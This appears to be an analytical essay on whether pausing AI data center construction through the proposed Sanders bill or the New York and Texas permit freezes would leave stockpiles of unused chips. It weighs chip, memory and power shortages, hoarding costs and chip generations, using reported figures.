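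According to Business Insider, Amazon pays for machines before it can use them because it has to compete harder with its rivals for Nvidia's chips. Zitron suspects that Nvidia also makes its customers order more than they need or lose their allocation. TechRadar's *Is the GPU stock crisis down to real shortages* reports Zitron's theory, but advises considerable caution about the original story and even more about his addition. Even without the theory, it is hard to name a single constraint. Amazon lacks power at particular sites this month, and it also takes chips early because it worries about getting enough of them later.

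Amazon is short of construction workers as well as electricity. Infobae reports that Prashant Kalyanaraman, who works on AWS infrastructure, told his team that Amazon would have to build housing for construction workers in West Texas because there weren't enough plumbers and electricians there.

Elon Musk expected this to happen to the whole industry, according to the Los Angeles Times. "Very soon, maybe even later this year", he said in 2026, "we'll be producing more chips than we can turn on". Amazon's billions of dollars' worth of racks in storage fit his forecast, but one company's stockpile doesn't establish a worldwide surplus. That spring, Musk's own AI company, xAI, had chips and power but not enough work for them. According to Second Thoughts, it couldn't make use of Colossus 1, one of its two giant data centers, and was handing it over to Anthropic.

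### The shortage of chips and memory

Chipmakers aren't struggling to sell their chips, which suggests that chips aren't piling up everywhere. Scientific American's *What is the AI compute crunch—and how will it affect chatbots?* reports that TSMC, the Taiwanese company that makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, announced in January 2026 that it would spend up to $56 billion that year on expansion, and that its customers were still asking for more. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI chief cools chipmakers’ inflated expectations* reports that Lisa Su, the head of Nvidia's competitor AMD, said demand was outpacing supply and forecast revenue growth of more than 80 percent in 2027. It also reports that Coherent, which makes optical parts for data centers, had already filled nearly all its capacity for 2027.

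Memory is probably the part in shortest supply. AI chips need a lot of it to supply them with data, and by May 2026 it made up nearly two-thirds of the cost of an AI chip's components, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. Second Thoughts cites a forecast that AI would take most of the world's output of DRAM, the standard kind of memory, in 2026 and 69 percent in 2027. Laptops and phones were already getting more expensive as a result. Micron, a big memory maker, had sold more than three-quarters of its fiscal 2027 output in advance, and its managers wouldn't say when supply would match demand.

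Memory makers can't keep increasing supply for AI by diverting production from other products. Once AI takes 69 percent of the output, little is left to divert, and further growth has to come from new factories. Memory supply therefore limits how many chips can pile up during a delay, however few data centers are built.

Full order books are still weaker evidence than they seem, because customers order extra when they expect a shortage. In late 2026, Altman similarly warned that several chipmakers were planning around huge purchases by OpenAI, Anthropic and a few others, and might be counting on the same orders, while the industry's ability to open new data centers was limited. But he also thought supply was still behind demand in the short term.

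Demand for AI is also outgrowing supply. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens, the small pieces of text that AI systems read and write, is growing much faster than the world's capacity to process them. Andy Jassy, Amazon's chief executive, said that Amazon couldn't meet all its customers' demand in 2026, even after raising its planned investment for that year to $220 billion. Like the rent for an H100, this shows that chips in operation are scarce, but not whether the shortage is of chips, electricity or something else.

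### Can America find the power?

The strongest case against a lasting power shortage is Epoch AI's *Is almost everyone wrong about America's AI power problem?* (2025). American power supply has barely grown in forty years. Epoch thinks weak growth in demand is a likelier reason than the one many people give, that the country has forgotten how to build more. Real electricity prices have been roughly flat for twenty years, and a shortage would normally have raised them.

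Epoch assumes that AI data centers in the United States will need 100 gigawatts by 2030 and examines where that power could come from. GE Vernova and Siemens, two of the three largest makers of gas turbines, plan to produce more than 200 gigawatts' worth by then, though they sell worldwide and to many customers besides data centers. Solar installation at the 2024 rate would add another 200 gigawatts in five years, which Epoch counts as about 40 gigawatts of usable data center capacity.

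Another source of power is the existing grid's spare capacity, which requires no new power plants. Utilities build enough capacity for the hottest afternoons, so some of it is idle most of the time. One study cited by Epoch found that the grid could supply data centers with about 76 gigawatts if they cut their electricity use over the year by 0.25 percent, with the cuts made at peak times. Epoch acknowledges that this estimate may be too optimistic, since nobody has tried this on anything like that scale.

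Companies also have a strong reason to buy whatever power they can find, even at high prices, rather than leave chips unused, because chips in the most advanced data centers cost about ten times as much as electricity. If a company spends $10 on chips for every $1 on power and the price of power triples, its combined bill rises from $11 to $13, or by 18 percent. Epoch expects power problems to add months to construction, but not years.

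Others are much gloomier. *The Rise of “Watt’s Law”*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, calls power the significant binding constraint on AI progress. Singh reports a Morgan Stanley estimate that American data center developers will be 32 gigawatts short through 2028, or 34 percent of what they need. That implies they need about 94 gigawatts in total, close to Epoch's 100 but two years earlier. So the two estimates may differ less on whether America can build the power than on whether it can do so in time.

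Some of the pessimism about electricity supply comes from bad arithmetic. TechRadar's *US data center power demand outpaces supply by 10x* cites a report by the insurance broker Howden, which found that data center power demand had grown by 19 percent a year since 2000 while the grid had grown by 2 percent a year. The "10x" in the headline seems to be the ratio between these growth rates, not between demand and supply. Data centers used only 5 percent of grid capacity in 2025, so they can grow much faster than the grid for a while.

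The same article forecasts that new factories should ease the hardware shortage by late 2027 or early 2028, while growing demand for power could halt new construction by 2030. If that's right, the main constraint will shift from chips and memory to power, and a facility delay in 2028 would leave more chips in storage than an identical delay in 2026.

### Different companies, different shortages

Amazon was short of both chips and power in 2024. Its retail business couldn't get enough GPUs throughout the year, even though AWS was buying them in huge numbers, according to Data Center Dynamics. That year, an internal document described limits on transmission lines in Oregon, Ohio and Virginia, and Fortune (2024) reported that some Amazon data centers there sometimes lacked the power to run fully. Amazon later solved the retail business's shortage with an internal program, Project Greenland.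 By August 2026, Amazon had racks in warehouses.

The shortage also varies by country. China can build power plants much faster than the United States, but Epoch points out that it has fewer and worse AI chips, and would still be behind even with unlimited electricity. Delaying power to Chinese data centers might therefore create very little overhang, because few chips would be sitting unused.

In the United States, a single regulatory decision can change a project's main shortage from chips to power. The Week's *Data centers* reports that New Mexico's regulators blocked a gas pipeline for Project Jupiter, a data center planned for Oracle, and that Oracle then issued a legal notice to protect itself financially if the project was late or never opened. The article also cites Goldman Sachs' estimate that only half of planned data center capacity may get built in the near term. But developers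 often announce more projects than they intend to finish, so many of the unbuilt data centers may never have had chips on order.

Even the leading AI companies don't necessarily face the same constraint as the industry. Most AI compute belongs to other users, as Epoch AI has pointed out, and OpenAI's and Anthropic's compute has grown faster than the world's total because they have taken a larger share of it. Anthropic's use of Colossus 1 is one example. As long as there are other users to outbid, a company with enough money can get more compute even if no new chips or buildings are added. Epoch expects this to become harder within a few years, once the leading companies have a much larger share and their growth depends on how much compute the world produces.

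### How many chips are waiting?

There is no reliable estimate of the stockpile of unused chips. The only figure for the whole industry comes from Zitron, who estimated in September 2026 that $200 billion to $300 billion worth of chips might be in storage or without power.

Nvidia took in $107.6 billion in its third quarter, a rate of about $430 billion a year. Zitron's range is between 46 and 70 percent of that. The comparison is rough because Nvidia also sells gaming cards and other companies also make AI chips.

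The estimate is even rougher when converted to gigawatts. If Microsoft's 2 gigawatts of AI hardware cost $50 billion, a gigawatt costs about $25 billion, and Zitron's estimated stockpile would need 8 to 12 gigawatts. The world's AI data centers had a total capacity of about 30 gigawatts at the end of 2025, according to Epoch AI's *AI energy use*. A stockpile needing 8 to 12 gigawatts would be more than enough reason to take the overhang objection seriously.

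One way to check the estimate is to calculate how long chips would wait. If chips enter and leave storage at a steady rate, the value in storage equals the value that arrives each month multiplied by the average number of months it stays. At $36 billion a month, a stockpile of $200 billion to $300 billion means an average wait of five and a half to eight and a half months for everything Nvidia sells. If half of the chips went straight into service, the other half would wait 11 to 17 months on average.

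Epoch's optimism about power doesn't rule out waits like these, because a delay too short to make much difference to AI's long-term growth can still leave many chips in storage. If a shortage adds six months to construction and buyers don't adjust their orders, six months' worth of chips pile up, which is about $215 billion at Nvidia's current rate.

The best-documented case is much smaller. If Amazon received everything it expected under Early Rack Receipt from August through November and installed none of it, it would have held $14 billion worth of racks, or about 3 percent of a year's Nvidia sales. It would take fourteen such holdings to reach Zitron's lower figure. Amazon may also have idle chips that it received in the ordinary way, but it surely installed some of the early racks.

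Better sales data wouldn't show how many chips are sitting idle. Epoch AI's *AI chips* includes a database of sales estimates based on financial reports and company disclosures, but a chip counts as sold whether it is running or still in its packaging. Chipmakers may not know either. Asa Fitch of the Wall Street Journal, quoted in The Week, suggests that they haven't raised the alarm about delays because they can't tell how much is being built. The evidence supports a stockpile worth billions of dollars, and perhaps tens of billions, but a figure in the hundreds of billions is a guess.

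### What a delay would add

The overhang objection depends less on the chips already in storage than on the chips a delay would add to them. In a made-up example, three companies each own enough chips to draw 6 gigawatts, and a delay deprives each of 2 gigawatts of sites.

| Company | Sites without the delay (GW) | Chips stored without it (GW) | Sites with the delay (GW) | Chips stored with it (GW) |
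|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 | 1 | 3 | 3 |
| B | 7 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| C | 8 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

The delay removes 6 gigawatts of sites but adds only 3 gigawatts of chips to storage. Company A was already short of power, so every site it loses leaves more chips idle. Company B has a spare gigawatt and stores chips only after losing it. Company C loses only space it wasn't using, so it stores none. When a company has fewer chips than it can power, a delay leaves chips idle only if it makes power scarcer than chips.

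Companies that run short of sites can also fit more chips into the ones they have. Nvidia says that around 30 percent of data centers' power doesn't go to AI, mostly because of cooling and losses on the way to the chips. In a 100-megawatt data center, that leaves 70 megawatts for AI. If engineers cut that share to 20 percent, the same connection could power 80 megawatts of AI hardware, or 14 percent more. Companies could then run some of their stored chips before the delay ended.

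A brief or local delay might therefore add very few chips to storage. A national ban on new data centers that lasted for years would add more if companies like B and C kept buying chips after filling their spare space. Power would then be the limit for nearly everyone, even if it isn't today.

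## Would chips still be made and stored, and what would they be worth?

A delay closes sites, and the chips meant for those sites have to go somewhere. Their owners can store them, somebody can install them in another place (displacement), or factories can leave them unmade. Every blocked chip meets one of these fates, so at any date:

blocked chips = stored chips + displaced chips + chips never made

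Only stored chips can come into use in a rush when the delay ends. In the hypothetical two-year delay, new sites fell from 6 gigawatts a year to 2, so 8 gigawatts of chips had nowhere to go and all of them were stored. If other countries had taken 3 gigawatts of those chips and factories had made 2 gigawatts fewer, only 3 gigawatts would have been stored.

### A chip in Malaysia isn't in a warehouse

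Purser argues in Asterisk against the Sanders bill, mainly because developers would build in friendlier places, as they did around Singapore during its pause on new data centers. Microsoft, Google and Amazon have committed billions of dollars to Malaysia, Thailand and Indonesia, and Saudi Arabia has earmarked $40 billion for AI.

Chips that move abroad can't also be stockpiled, so the stronger this argument is, the weaker the overhang objection has to be, and vice versa. If 70 percent of the blocked chips would move abroad, the stockpile could hold at most 30 percent, and less than that if factories slow down. It is still consistent to make both objections to the same moratorium.

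How the chips divide depends mainly on how much of the world the delay covers. If only one state blocks new data centers, the chips can go to many other places. NVIDIA said in its *Q2 2027 Earnings Call* (2026) that it expected "neoclouds", smaller cloud companies that specialize in renting out AI chips, to end 2026 with 8 gigawatts, up from about 3 a year earlier. They operate in Armenia, India, Malaysia and Australia as well as the United States. If a ban covered the whole United States, the chips would be much harder to place elsewhere. Purser cites a projection that data center capacity in the Middle East will grow from 1 gigawatt to 3.3 over five years, less than half a gigawatt a year. American companies accounted for 62 percent of Nvidia's sales in the quarter to July 2026, though some of those chips went to other countries.

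Displacement is also slow when nobody has started on the new site. Jensen Huang, then Nvidia's chief executive, said on the same call that land, power and a building are often two or three years away. A displaced chip might therefore spend a year or two in a warehouse before anyone installs it abroad. It would count as stored at first, but if it were installed before the moratorium ended, it wouldn't add to the rush afterwards.

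The Sanders bill tries to prevent this by restricting exports of computing equipment to countries without comparable AI rules. If the restrictions worked, they would answer much of the displacement objection, but the chips that would have gone abroad would be stored or never made. So the better a moratorium is at preventing evasion, the more seriously its supporters have to take the overhang objection. A looser export policy would weaken the overhang objection and strengthen the displacement objection. According to VectorShift's summary of Nvidia's November 2025 earnings call, Huang thought China could buy about $50 billion of AI chips a year if Nvidia could sell its competitive models there.

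### Parts ordered for next year

Whether factories keep making chips depends on how far ahead companies have ordered. Nvidia designs chips but relies on others to make them, and it reserves factory capacity well in advance. It buys processors from TSMC, memory from Samsung, SK hynix and Micron, and other parts and services from many smaller suppliers.

By October 25, 2026, Nvidia had committed $390 billion to parts and capacity, up from $119 billion six months earlier. It expects to make $69 billion of these purchases by late January 2027, $203 billion in the following year, $92 billion in the year after that and $26 billion later, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026).

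The $203 billion would cover nearly everything Nvidia needs for its 2027 sales. Its results and forecasts imply revenue of about $740 billion in the fiscal year that ends in January 2028. Nvidia expects the cost of goods to be 27 or 28 percent of revenue, which would be a little over $200 billion. If a moratorium began at the end of 2026, Nvidia would therefore already have ordered most of the parts for the next year's chips. It has ordered less than half as much for the year after, so it would have more freedom to cut back then.

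Customers also plan years ahead, though less firmly. In August 2026, Amazon and Nvidia announced a plan to install another two million GPUs in Amazon's data centers during 2027 and 2028. IBTimes UK reports that a full rack of 72 GPUs draws 142 kilowatts, so two million GPUs would need about 4 gigawatts.

Nvidia's commitments to its suppliers don't oblige its customers to buy anything. If customers canceled their orders, the stockpile of finished chips would still exist, but it would belong to Nvidia. Nvidia already held $32 billion of inventory in July 2026, partly in preparation for a new product.

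Prepayments make production even harder to stop. Colette Kress, Nvidia's finance chief, has said the company could give suppliers prepayments or other financial help to expand. A supplier that has spent a prepayment on building half a factory will probably finish it. The finished factory will cost nearly as much to own idle as busy, so its managers will want to keep it running.

Nvidia could also cut its prices. It keeps about 75 cents of every dollar of sales after paying for the goods, so it could halve the price of a chip and still make money on it. Customers would be more willing to store chips at the lower price. But the discount would hurt Nvidia's later sales, because the chips customers stored would compete with the newer ones it hopes to sell when construction resumes.

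All this favors the overhang objection, at least for a delay of a year or so. Chips ordered before the moratorium would keep arriving, and someone would have to find space for them.

### Few other buyers

Uses besides AI couldn't absorb today's output of GPUs. NVIDIA (2026) reported revenue of $96.2 billion for the quarter to July 2026, of which $89.0 billion came from data centers. Everything else, including chips for gaming PCs, cars and robots, brought in $7.2 billion. GPUs' many other uses may still make it hard for governments to stop chip research, as Belrose argued in 2023.

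Nvidia's other businesses would have to more than double to make up for a fall of a tenth in data center sales, and grow fivefold to make up for a fall of a third. Some of its data center customers are banks, drug companies and scientific laboratories, but they need powered sites too.

The lack of other buyers makes storage more likely in the short run, since liquid-cooled AI racks can't be sold to gamers. But it also makes production fall faster in the long run, because chipmakers can't count on other customers to keep their factories busy.

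Memory is different because almost every computer and phone needs it. AI companies have reserved much of the world's output through long-term deals, according to The Indian Express' *‘Terrible’ to have RAM sitting in PCs*. If those companies wanted to postpone their purchases, memory makers might be glad to let them, because other customers are waiting. An analyst quoted in TechRadar's *Nearly half of US data centers planned for 2026 canceled or delayed* says that memory costs for makers of consumer products had risen about fivefold since early 2025. If memory meant for AI chips went into laptops instead, those chips would not be made.

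In its filing for the July quarter, NVIDIA (2026) warns shareholders that customers may postpone purchases of new chips because they lack data centers to put them in. Companies list even unlikely risks in such filings, so the warning isn't a forecast. But Nvidia has also guaranteed up to $105 billion of lease and power payments for a campus in Ohio that OpenAI will use, where the first of nine data centers should open in 2028 or early 2029. It would have little reason to take on that risk if it could rely on customers to buy chips they had nowhere to run.

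The earlier example assumed that factories would keep making 6 gigawatts' worth of chips a year however long the delay lasted. In this version, the delay lasts three years and output either stays the same or falls by 2 gigawatts a year.

| Year of delay | New sites (GW) | Stored if output stays at 6 GW (GW) | Output if it falls (GW) | Stored if output falls (GW) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 4 |
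| 2 | 2 | 8 | 4 | 6 |
| 3 | 2 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

After one year, the stockpile is the same in both cases. After three years, it is half as big in the case where output falls, and it has stopped growing because factories make only as many chips as the remaining sites can take. These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how quickly output would fall. Nvidia's order book suggests output would stay high for about a year and could drop sharply after that.

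The fall would come sooner if nobody knew when the delay would end. A chipmaker that expects its customers back in twelve months can build up stock if it has the money. If the delay lasts until politicians reach an agreement, the chipmaker has to guess how much stock it will need, and its stored chips get older in the meantime.

### Keeping a place in the queue

Companies may keep buying chips they can't use because they fear losing their place in the queue. Nvidia said in August 2026 that its customers' forecasts implied sales would double in the following fiscal year, but it could make only about 70 percent more. It expected supply to fall short until at least January 2028. Even after Nvidia raised its growth forecast to 75 percent, it could deliver only seven-eighths of the chips customers wanted.

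A modest delay might therefore leave no chips in storage. If it stopped the customers who placed one-eighth of the orders from buying, the other customers could take every chip, provided they had somewhere to put them. But they might not want them all, because some of the orders are probably precautionary.

A company with a blocked site has reasons to keep its chip order. IBTimes UK points out that a buyer that waits for a data center to be ready could miss its delivery window and keep its own customers waiting. Tom's Hardware reports that Nvidia is honoring the prices of existing orders despite higher costs, and will introduce new prices in its next fiscal year to make up for those costs. A customer that canceled and reordered would probably pay more and wait longer.

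Whether hoarding chips makes sense depends on how much it costs to store them. Huang said a gigawatt of data center costs about $60 billion, of which $40 billion goes to Nvidia if the chips are Vera Rubins, its newest generation. At that rate, a 100-megawatt hall would cost $4 billion for Nvidia's equipment and $2 billion for everything else.

The chips lose value every year. Nvidia's agreements to rent capacity back from AI cloud companies typically last six years. If chips are also useful for six years, $4 billion worth of them loses about $670 million in value a year. At an interest rate of 6 percent, the money tied up in them costs another $240 million a year. Storing them for a year therefore costs about $900 million, plus warehouse rent and insurance.

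Suppose a company that cancels its chip order has to wait a year for new chips after its hall opens. If the building lasts 20 years, it loses $100 million in value during that empty year, and interest on it adds $120 million. The company also misses a year's profit. If that profit would have been $1.6 billion, the wait costs about $1.8 billion in total, and the company should be willing to store its chips for up to two years to avoid it. If the profit would have been only $230 million, the company should store them for no more than six months.

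This arithmetic makes hoarding look better than it is, because it leaves out the better chips that the company could buy by waiting. Still, it shows why sensible companies might stockpile chips during a boom. Huang, whose company sells the equipment, says AI computing is very profitable at present.

Hoarding would make less sense during a national moratorium, though, because everyone's sites would be late and the queue would get shorter. If canceling meant waiting a month instead of a year, it would cost the more profitable company about $150 million, and storage would be worthwhile for only two months. Companies stockpile chips today because they fear missing out, and that fear depends on most other buyers having somewhere to plug chips in. Companies might take some time to notice that the queue had shortened, and they would store the chips they bought in the meantime.

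Some companies can't afford to hoard chips. The biggest cloud companies, which bought $48.7 billion of the $89.0 billion in data center equipment that Nvidia sold in the July quarter, can pay for a year of idle chips, but the expense would still hurt them. Amazon's free cash flow, the money left over after its investments, fell from $18.2 billion to minus $7.6 billion in a year, according to Infobae. Kalyanaraman, of AWS, reportedly said that free cash flow from Amazon's AI business was deeply negative and that he expected it to stay that way for another couple of years.

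Smaller cloud companies and AI developers are in a weaker position. Nvidia says they have plenty of demand but struggle to borrow, because lenders usually want to see a long-term customer before they finance a data center. Without a working data center, they would have no rental income to repay the loan. Chris Bryant of Bloomberg, quoted in The Week, compares the boom to musical chairs, in which the losers will have chips but nowhere to install them. He says that almost half of the planned American data centers belong to first-time developers. If some of these developers went bankrupt during a moratorium, richer companies with spare space would probably acquire their chips and take them out of storage before the moratorium ended.

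### What a hundred megawatts can hold

A stored chip loses value mainly because newer chips deliver more performance per watt.

A company that buys several years' worth of current-generation chips at once can fill its future sites only with chips that are already out of date. Nadella was wary of this when he spoke about the chips Microsoft couldn't plug in. Zuhair's headline sums up his attitude: *Microsoft CEO Doesn’t Want to Buy NVIDIA’s AI GPUs “Beyond One Generation”*.

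NVIDIA (2025) reported that its Blackwell chips did ten times as much work per megawatt as the previous generation, Hopper, on a benchmark for running AI models. In August 2026, Nvidia said the next generation, Vera Rubin, would do 30 times as much per megawatt as the best Blackwell systems. These are Nvidia's figures for products it sells, and they may not apply to training or to older kinds of work.

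Even a far smaller gain would matter. Suppose a company finishes a 100-megawatt hall after a two-year delay and has enough stored chips to fill it. Those chips would supply 100 units of computing. New chips that do twice as much per watt would supply 200 units from the same power. If the company can get enough new chips and power is the limit, it loses one unit of computing for every megawatt it uses on stored chips.

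The advantage might be smaller than a factor of two. Singh cites an Epoch AI estimate that GPUs use only about 40 percent of the power in the most advanced data centers at peak. If new GPUs needed half as much power per unit of computing, but cooling, networking and other equipment needed as much per unit as before, each unit would take 80 percent of the old power. The hall would then supply 125 units instead of 200.

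Another advantage of stored chips is that the company has already paid for them. New ones for the hall would cost about $4 billion and add 100 units. The company should buy them only if the income from those 100 units over the life of the chips, plus whatever it could get by selling the old chips, would exceed $4 billion. Otherwise it should use the old ones. So a company short of power has the strongest reason to leave its stockpile unused when computing is most valuable.

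Whether a company installs stored racks or new ones may depend on the building, since a hall designed before the delay may suit the stored racks but need expensive changes for new ones. Zuhair expects the power of a rack to increase a hundredfold between the generation Nvidia introduced in 2020 and a future design.

A stockpile becomes much more useful when there is more powered space than new chips can fill. This table assumes the company has 100 megawatts' worth of chips in storage and installs new chips before stored ones.

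| Powered space opened (MW) | New chips available (MW) | Stored chips used (MW) | Computing added (units) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 100 | 0 | 200 |
| 200 | 100 | 100 | 300 |
| 200 | 200 | 0 | 400 |
| 300 | 100 | 100 | 300 |

In the last row, 100 megawatts of space stays empty because the company has run out of chips. In general, a company that prefers new chips uses stored ones only for the space that new ones can't fill:

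stored chips used = powered space opened − new chips available

The overhang objection assumes that power is scarce during the delay, since otherwise the chips wouldn't pile up. It also assumes that power is plentiful afterwards, since otherwise the owners wouldn't want the old chips. This is a problem for the objection, because the same law would have to cause the shortage and then, when it ended, free up more power than new chips could use.

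Nvidia's sales give a rough idea of how much powered space new chips would fill. It sold $107.6 billion worth of data center equipment in the quarter to October 2026, including nearly $20 billion of Vera Rubin systems. Nvidia puts its revenue at about $40 billion per gigawatt of Vera Rubin and $25 billion per gigawatt of Blackwell. If everything else it sold was Blackwell, the quarter's sales would fill about 4 gigawatts, or 16 a year. If Nvidia kept producing at that rate, powered space would have to open faster than 16 gigawatts a year before anyone needed the stored chips, even if no other company were making chips.

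The threshold would be lower after a long delay, because Nvidia would have cut production and might need a year to restore it. New chips would be scarce when the sites opened. A smaller stockpile could therefore be more useful than a bigger one, if the production cuts that kept it small had also reduced the supply of new chips.

### Old chips are still busy

Customers still pay well for older chips, though nobody would use scarce electricity to run a Hopper if Nvidia's claims for Blackwell and Vera Rubin applied to all kinds of work. A Hopper would then do less than one three-hundredth as much per watt as a Vera Rubin. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Compute Shortage Challenges ‘Bubble’ Narrative* (2026) reported in April that the price of computing time on Nvidia chips had risen by about 48 percent in recent months. According to VectorShift's summary of the November 2025 call, all of Nvidia's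 chips in data centers were fully in use, including Hoppers and the older Amperes.

Nvidia's description, "fully in use", covers only installed chips, so it can be true while others sit in warehouses. But it is consistent with what Amazon and Google have said about their own old machines, and it suggests that two years in storage wouldn't make a chip worthless. A chip with a six-year life would lose about a third of its value in that time, or less if companies really keep chips for seven or eight years.

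However, an old chip that is already running has a building, power and cooling, and its owner loses income while workers replace it. A chip in a warehouse has to compete with new ones for space in a data center. According to the same earnings call, customers kept every installed Hopper busy, but Nvidia's sales of new Hoppers had fallen to about $2 billion in the quarter, out of $51.2 billion in data center revenue. Part of the fall came from limits on sales to China and Nvidia's switch to Blackwell. Even so, customers with space to fill were mostly choosing the newer chip.

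The heavy use of old chips may also mean that new ones are scarce. If so, the evidence that stored chips would keep their value comes from a shortage, when few chips should need storing. Supporters of the overhang objection can reply that the shortage would return when the moratorium ended, because thousands of new sites would compete for chips. That would be true if the sites opened quickly enough.

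During a long delay, owners would also have a reason to put new chips in their existing halls and store the old ones. Suppose a company has one running hall of 100 megawatts, filled with old chips that supply 100 units of computing, and has just received new chips that could supply 200. If it stores the new chips until a second hall opens, its computing rises from 100 units to 300 on that day. If it puts the new chips in the first hall and stores the old ones, it has 200 units during the delay and 300 after it, so the jump is half as big.

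Swaps like this cost money, and many old halls can't cool the newest racks. But swapping would become more attractive as the delay went on and the gap between generations grew. Companies would then run their best chips wherever they could and store their worst, so a stockpile of 8 gigawatts could hold much less computing power than 8 gigawatts of the latest chips. When new sites opened, the stored chips would compete with a generation that didn't exist when the delay began.

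## What do data center moratoria block, and how do they end?

Stored chips can come into use quickly only if buildings are ready for them. A moratorium would therefore cause the rush that the overhang objection predicts only if it stopped projects late, so that nearly finished sites piled up along with the chips, and then ended suddenly. Most of the moratoria that American governments have adopted or proposed stop projects much earlier. Two older moratoria, in Singapore and Ireland, ended with stricter rules for new data centers.

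### A national freeze in mid-construction

The bill by Senator Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez would do the most to create an overhang, because it would cover the whole country and stop work already under way. Congress hasn't passed it. If it doesn't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

Sanders's *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* defines an AI data center as any site used to develop or run AI models at scale, whatever its size. Sites above 20 megawatts also count if they have high-power racks or liquid cooling. Ocasio-Cortez (2026) proposed the same terms in the House, in a bill with the same title. Both bills would ban starting or continuing construction of such sites, with no exemption for projects that are almost finished.

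A moratorium that halted construction would leave some buildings nearly finished, but their number couldn't grow while it lasted. Suppose 6 gigawatts of sites are within a year of completion when the moratorium starts. The same 6 gigawatts will be within a year of completion when it ends, whether it lasts two years or five. Builders could open those sites in the first year afterward, but they would have opened about as much in any ordinary year. Chips could pile up during the moratorium for as long as factories kept making them, while the supply of buildings to house them stayed the same.

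Companies could prepare in other ways. The bill covers a data center and the equipment on its site, so a company could still build a power plant somewhere else, finish its designs and stock up on electrical equipment. All of this would help it build faster once the moratorium ended.

The bill also bans upgrades to existing AI data centers. It doesn't define "upgrading", but its definition of a data center includes server racks, so replacing old racks with new ones would probably count. If so, companies couldn't run their newest chips in existing data centers during the delay, and the jump in compute afterward would be larger.

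The bill's export restrictions would also make it hard to send the chips abroad. To receive them, other countries would need laws like the ones that would lift the moratorium. Even the United States hasn't passed such laws, so hardly any country would qualify at first. The export ban has no end date and would still apply after construction resumed, so owners of stored chips would then have to compete for American sites.

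To end the moratorium, Congress would have to pass laws that require federal approval of AI products before release, share the economic gains of AI with workers, and protect people who live near data centers. One of these laws would also have to expressly end the moratorium. Construction could then legally resume everywhere on the same day, but communities could reject a new data center, and developers would have to show that it wouldn't raise electricity bills or harm the environment. Developers would probably meet these conditions at different times in different places.

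A later Congress could also repeal the moratorium without passing any of the protections. That would be much closer to the sudden end that the objection assumes.

### A freeze on paperwork in New York

New York's moratorium affects projects at a much earlier stage. On July 14, 2026, Governor Kathy Hochul signed an executive order that stopped the state's environmental department from processing certain permits for data centers of 50 megawatts or more. *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026), by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, explains that these are discretionary permits, such as those for wetlands, air pollution and water. The order exempts facilities used mainly for manufacturing, research, education or medical care. It also doesn't affect local permits, so a project of any size can go ahead if it needs no discretionary permit from the state.

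Projects whose state applications were complete before July 14 can also proceed, according to the law firm Foley & Lardner's *New York just pressed pause on large data center permitting* (2026). This exempts many of the projects that were furthest along, so the freeze mostly delays projects still being planned and should leave few finished buildings empty. The state's grid operator had requests from data centers for nearly 12 gigawatts in May 2026, and Hochul counted 30 pending applications, according to WXXI News' *Gov. Hochul once resisted a data center pause* (2026).

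Hochul's moratorium lasts until the Department of Public Service finishes studying data centers' environmental effects. The order sets no end date, though Hochul calls it a one-year moratorium. In a related inquiry into grid connections, the department must hold a technical conference by the end of 2026 and publish proposals by February 12, 2027. The state plans to lift the moratorium once it settles its standards for new data centers, according to CBS News' *New York enacts nation's first statewide moratorium on data centers*.

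Hochul has already described some of the rules she wants. In WAMC's *Gov. Hochul, with AOC and Pat Ryan* (2026), she says developers should build only in communities that want data centers, and suggests they pay those communities $1 million per megawatt. A one-gigawatt campus would owe $1 billion, which is less than 2 percent of the $60 billion that Huang says it costs to build and equip one. The charge alone wouldn't put off many developers, but the need for local consent might, and it would also spread new projects out over time.

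New York could soon have a second moratorium. On June 4, the legislature passed a bill that would halt state permits for data centers of 20 megawatts or more for one year, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Hochul hadn't acted on the bill by November 23 and had until the end of the year to sign or veto it, according to WXXI News' *NY Gov. Hochul vetoes bill that would have required AI accuracy warnings* (2026). Tech:NYC, a trade group whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, prefers Hochul's order to the bill.

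### Stop and start in Texas

Texas has come closer to blocking projects at a late stage. On August 3, 2026, Governor Abbott paused Batch Zero, a process through which large electricity users were seeking connections to the state's main grid. On September 21, he also told the state's environmental agency to stop issuing permits to data centers until ERCOT, which runs the grid, had finished auditing the projects proposed for connection. He set no date for the permit halt to end (National Law Review, *Texas Governor Directs a Halt on Data Center Permitting*, 2026).

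A long freeze at this stage could leave finished halls without power, and Texas has enough construction under way for this to matter. Zeitlin's *What a Bluer Texas Means for Energy and Data Centers* cites an estimate by the research firm Modo Energy that about 25 gigawatts of data centers are under construction there. Those data centers could hold about a year and a half of Nvidia's chip output at its late-2026 rate.

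But much of this construction seems to have been unaffected by the freeze. About 300 large data centers faced possible delays, while many other projects weren't covered, according to KERA News' *Gov. Abbott has ordered a 'pause' on data center approvals* (2026). *Texas’ First Data-Center Permit After The Freeze Went To SpaceX’s $24B Starbase* (Kern, 2026) reports that Oracle had delivered six of the eight buildings on an Abilene campus by September 10, and that Epoch AI estimates the last two came online around November 1, in the middle of the freeze. It also mentions a Chevron power plant that will supply Microsoft without using the grid.

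Much of what the freeze did hold up might never have been built anyway. ERCOT's queue contains requests for 474 gigawatts, more than five times the highest demand its grid has ever met. The chair of Texas's utility commission said in June that much of this demand would never arrive. Developers often request connections in several places and build in only one. A state law passed in 2025 requires them to disclose duplicate requests in Texas and prove that they control the site.

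The permit freeze lasted eight weeks. The environmental agency resumed normal reviews on November 16, and one of its first permits apparently went to SpaceX for a $24 billion data center. The agency said ERCOT had told it the audit was complete, according to FOX 7 Austin's *Texas data center permits moving forward again following Abbott pause*. But on December 3, ERCOT was planning to finish the audit by December 10 and present it a week later, according to KEDT's *ERCOT asks data centers to publicly disclose energy, water usage* (2026). Kern explains the discrepancy by saying ERCOT had only finished collecting the information. The freeze on grid connections depended on the same audit.

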